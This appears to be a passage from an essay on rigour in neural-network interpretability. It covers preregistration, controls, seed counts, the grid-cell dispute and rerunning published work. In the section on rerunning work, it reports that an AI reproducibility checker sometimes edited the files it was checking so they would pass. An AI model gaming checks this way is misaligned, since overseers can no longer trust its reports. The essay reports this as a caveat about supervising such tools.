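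Without a written plan, the auditor could try six layers, three definitions of distance and two scores, which makes 36 analyses. If these were independent and there were no real effect, the chance of at least one passing the 0.05 threshold would be $1 - 0.95^{36} \approx 84\%$. The analyses overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

Preregistration means publishing such a plan, with a date, before collecting the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists it among the reforms that psychology adopted after its replication crisis, along with registered reports, in which a journal accepts a study based on its design. Nobody appears to have measured whether preregistration makes interpretability findings more reliable. The nearest examples are partial. Rachum and colleagues published their design and predictions for EvalXRL before they had results. The Wordle testbed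 used thresholds set in advance, which made failures clear but did not prevent a result from passing by chance.

### Testing the harness and the method

The auditor replays a saved rollout with the same network, level and random numbers, and requires identical pictures, activations and actions. Even a whole training run can be repeated exactly. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) retrained a language model in a fixed configuration, and all five repeats matched bit for bit. Moving to a different type of processor could change the model's output from the first training step, so a mismatch between two machines doesn't prove that the harness is faulty.

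Next, the hook replaces the layer's output with an exact copy of itself, and the action probabilities must stay the same to the last digit. The hook then sets the whole layer to zero. If the network has no memory and no route around that layer, the action probabilities should be the same for every frame, because no information about the picture gets through. The score is less reliable for this check, since an agent that moves right blindly can still reach the coin in more than half of levels.

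A harness that labels every frame one step late passes all of these tests. An auditor can catch this error by moving an enemy five tiles at a random moment and checking that the picture and the recorded distance change in the same row. The best evidence that such direct comparisons work is Gou and Lu's step ledger, which exposed faults that learning curves did not show.

For a positive control, the auditor trains an agent with an extra linear output that predicts the distance to the nearest enemy. If that output becomes accurate, a linear probe on the layer feeding it must succeed too. A version that doesn't require training a new agent adds the true distance, mixed with noise, to one unit in an existing recording to find out how faint a signal the probe can detect.

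The negative control is an agent trained on levels where enemies are harmless. A probe may well decode the distance to an enemy from this agent's activations, since enemies still appear in the picture. But training doesn't reward this agent for timing its jumps by them, so an edit that shifts its jumps as well as the original agent's is probably just disrupting the network.

### The null and the intervention

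Suppose the probe reaches an $R^2$ of 0.62 on one random frame from each of 1,000 new levels. The same probe reaches 0.08 from a count of elapsed steps, 0.40 from the raw picture, and at most 0.45 from any of 20 untrained networks. Using one frame per level avoids correlated time steps, and beating all 20 untrained networks is just enough for significance at the 0.05 level. So training made the distance easier to decode.

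The auditor then places two enemies in each level. The probe's output follows the nearest enemy when it is ahead of the character, but follows the more distant enemy ahead when the nearest one is behind. The claim is therefore false by the auditor's own criterion. "Distance to the nearest enemy ahead" fits the data and makes sense for an agent that mostly runs right, but the auditor got this version from these levels and has to test it on new ones. If nobody had written down the first claim, it would have been easy to reword it and present the same data as confirmation.

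Suppose the narrower claim passes on fresh levels, and the auditor then shifts the activations along the probe's direction so that an enemy seems two tiles closer. The agent jumps 3.1 steps sooner on average, while shifts of the same length in 20 random directions change the timing by at most 1.4 steps. In the agent trained with harmless enemies, a similar edit has no clear effect. This is reasonable evidence that the first agent uses the signal. The comparison with random directions takes little extra work and is worth doing, as the Sokoban steering experiments showed.

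### How many seeds

In a 2018 study of agents' scores, Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed so much that they could have come from two algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues, also studying scores, showed in 2021 that comparisons of Atari agents based on a few runs each were unreliable, and they recommended reporting intervals instead of single averages.

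Behaviour that the reward does not directly target can vary much more than the score. Feng and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions, and measured how often it admitted failure when it got a puzzle wrong. Across 20 runs that differed only in seed, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 0.340 to 0.490, while the rate of admitting failure ranged from 0.257 to 0.903. Depending on the seed, a researcher with one run could have reported that such training produces a model that usually admits failure or usually doesn't.

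The rate also varied when the seed was fixed. The researchers changed how the software split up its calculations, which altered only rounding, and the rate ranged from 0.186 to 0.848 across six such configurations. In each of eight tests, they also restarted training ten times from a single saved halfway point, using different random numbers each time. In the most extreme test, the final rate ranged from 0.112 to 0.880.

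A further experiment suggests when to expect this. The researchers taught the model to say "Thanks for the question" with no rule about when, and after reinforcement learning the phrase appeared in between 0% and 90% of answers, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to say it, the model followed the rule perfectly at the end of training in 19 of 20 runs. CoinRun's reward favours some way of avoiding enemies but doesn't determine how the network represents them, so the distance signal could plausibly differ between seeds, although this extrapolates from language models to a game.

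The arithmetic of seeds is simple. If a fraction $q$ of all training runs would produce a mechanism, the chance of finding it in all of $n$ runs is $q^n$. The lowest value of $q$ that the data do not rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$q_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the mechanism appears in five out of five runs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it arises in more than about 55% of runs, since $0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.55$. This is a much weaker claim than "agents trained on CoinRun track enemies".

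| Runs, all showing the mechanism | It arises in more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% of runs |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A single run without the mechanism greatly weakens the evidence from five seeds. If four of the five show it, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on the share of all runs that have it is only 34%. Even when a fifth of all runs lack the mechanism, all five seeds will show it about a third of the time, because $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$.

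The network that suggested the claim should not count towards the total. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found path channels in their original Sokoban network and in four more. They worked out what to look for in the original, so only the other four are independent tests, and the limit is $0.05^{1/4} \approx 47\%$. The auditor also has to decide in advance what counts as finding the mechanism, because unit numbers don't match across networks and a long enough search will turn up something in each. The plan should also cover how to treat seeds that never learn the game.

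Testing agents on more levels does not make up for using too few training seeds. An auditor who tests five agents on 1,000 levels each may measure each agent precisely, but still has only five observations about training.

### Grid cells, and what 100 retrainings missed

In a well-known dispute about units in navigation networks, the original researchers retrained their networks far more than five times. Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain that fire whenever the animal is at a point of a hexagonal lattice covering the floor. They appear to help the animal keep track of its position from its own movements, which is called path integration.

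In *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a network to path-integrate in a simulated square arena. In one layer, 129 of 512 units had activity that was significantly more hexagonal than in a null made by shuffling each unit's patches of activity. The researchers retrained the network 100 times and found a similar share each time, 23% on average. By the formula above, such units arise in more than 97% of runs. They then built the network into a reinforcement learning agent that found its way to goals in mazes. DeepMind (2018) described the units as "strikingly similar to biological grid cells".

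The null turned out to be too weak. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) compared the units with blurred random noise. Blurring leaves smooth blobs, some of which happen to line up in a roughly hexagonal pattern. The units scored no higher than the noise. All 100 retrainings used the original null, so the same error affected every one.

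The runs also shared their training settings. Banino and colleagues reported that grid-like units did not appear without regularisation such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. Yet they wrote that grid-like units emerge in "a generic network trained to path integrate".

*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) varied the settings as well as the seeds, training more than 11,000 networks. Most learned to path-integrate, but few had even one unit above the threshold for a grid. In the main architecture, regular grids depended on a training target in which each output unit is active near its own spot in the arena and suppressed in a ring around it. The width of that target also set the spacing of the grid. When the researchers gave the output units several spots and varied sizes, as real place cells have, the networks still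 path-integrated but the grids vanished.

They also found that three earlier papers described one formula for the target while the code used another, and that networks trained on the published formula did not form grids. In one search of a promising range, one run out of 1,086 outscored the usual grid-forming networks. Two runs with the same settings but different seeds did poorly, so anyone who published only the best run would have shown a striking grid that was not reproducible.

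The share of the 11,000 networks with grids depends on which settings Schaeffer and colleagues chose to sweep, so it doesn't measure how often grids arise in general. They concentrated on settings that had produced grids before, which favoured the claim they were criticising.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that grids had appeared exactly where their theory predicted. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the theory explains how the target produces grids, not how path integration does. They said the reply defended the target as robust by showing results for widths from 11 to 13 cm, whereas the original sweep had covered 8 to 20 cm and found grids disappearing. They repeated the wider sweep with networks as large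 as those in the reply and got the same result.

The two groups also disagreed about a simpler target without the ring. Sorscher's group released code in which this target produced square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the lattices depended on heavy dropout and on particular learning rate and optimiser settings, and that removing the dropout eliminated them without harming path integration. They used blurred noise as a negative control and networks known to form grids as a positive control. The positive control showed that their method could detect grids, so a faulty method did not explain their failure to find any.

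Much of the disagreement is about how the 2023 theory paper summarizes its results. Schaeffer and colleagues complain that its highlights, summary and introduction omit the special target. They are right about the highlights, which say that networks trained to path-integrate with nonnegative firing develop grid cells. But a short box on the same page says that outputs with a suppressed surround are essential. A hurried reader could easily miss this and accept the broader claim in the highlights.

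In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) argue that the need for finely tuned settings is not a fatal objection, since the brain might use exactly those settings. They consider the choice of target a more serious problem, because real place cells do not have the required shape. They also give path integration a larger role than the critics do. Without it, the special target produces hexagonal units whose lattices fall into two groups rotated 30° from each other. Adding path integration aligns the lattices, as in the brain. They conclude that path integration, a need to encode position, and biological constraints such as nonnegative activity together produce grids robustly, though the exact set of necessary constraints is still unclear.

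eLife's reviewers of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* object that it blurs the distinction between using grid-cell models to test whether grid cells serve path integration and assuming that they do in order to find out what else is needed. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network that path-integrates without grid cells.

A network doesn't necessarily rely on its units that look like grid cells. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) removed units from a path-integrating network of 4,096. Removing those with the highest grid scores hurt performance about as much as removing units at random. Removing units from a different group of 604, most of which responded in bands across the arena, did much more damage. But in Banino and colleagues' agent, silencing the most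 grid-like units in its memory of the goal lowered the score to 126.1, compared with 152.5 for silencing other units. The networks and tasks were different, so both results can be right.

For the CoinRun audit, this means reporting every layer, probe and training setting the auditor tried, including those where the signal was missing. It is also worth varying a few shared choices, such as network size or the number of training levels, before spending the whole budget on seeds.

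### Rerunning published work

The most direct evidence on rerunning comes from work on language models. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system that checks interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. They tried it on 30 projects, which human experts also assessed using the same checklists. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure.

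That figure does not mean 90% of published findings are wrong, because an AI research agent produced 20 of the 30 projects and people wrote the other ten. The checklist also counted missing packages and repetitive code as failures, and an item passed only if all three automated runs passed it.

Some failures affected conclusions. One report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72, because the code had used only the first 20 examples, which was not disclosed. Another concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the original performance. In a third, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts. Among the human-written projects, one lacked the code for its probes and for its tests against attacks, and another included a notebook that would not open.

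The human experts found 87 failures. The AI system found 67 of these and 51 others. If all the reported failures were real and the humans and the AI system missed failures independently, both missed about 15 more. Each project had only one human reviewer, and all three reviewers were among the paper's authors. The AI system also needed supervision, since in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was checking so they would pass.

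A person took 2.2 hours on average to check a project, and often more than 3.35 hours for human-written code. The AI system usually needed under half an hour for the agents' projects and about an hour for the others. An AI reviewer that could read the files but not run them agreed with the experts far less often.

Rerunning the same code also reproduces its mistakes. The checker found the 20-example shortcut by following the written instructions instead of copying the code, and Schaeffer and colleagues exposed the mismatched formula by training networks on the published version. A second CoinRun auditor should therefore write the code for at least the distance labels and the probe from the description alone.

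Rechecking a finding takes less work when the rollouts have been saved. Masters and colleagues rescored stored outputs from several benchmarks and found that changing only the scoring rule could move a result by 20.9 percentage points. On one benchmark, it reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a public set of tool-use records, 20.6% of the responses certified as safe had made forbidden tool calls. With stored CoinRun rollouts, a second auditor could test "nearest enemy ahead" against "nearest enemy" without playing any levels, but would need the network's weights to repeat the interventions.

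### The case against doing all of this

The full protocol takes about eight days for one claim about a small agent, and most early ideas are wrong. Suppose a researcher has 20 hunches, of which one is right. Checking them all in full would take 160 days. If half a day of quick tests eliminates 15 of the wrong ones, the total falls below 50 days. For a large model that takes weeks to train, even five extra seeds may be impractical.

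A plan fixed too early can also commit researchers to the wrong measurement. The auditor noticed that the CoinRun agent ignores enemies behind it only by looking at cases where the original claim failed. The discovery of the Sokoban agent's path channels also began with open-ended inspection. Banino and colleagues' claim was too broad, but it helped start the work that identified which ingredients produce grids.

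Strict tests also miss real effects. The session permutation test, for example, missed most of the true action-value neurons. A researcher who applied it to every early hypothesis would discard most of the correct ones.

These are reasons to postpone the time-consuming checks until someone wants to state the claim as a finding. They don't apply to the harness tests, which take less than an hour, or to keeping a list of what was tried, since this takes almost no time and the list is very hard to reconstruct later.
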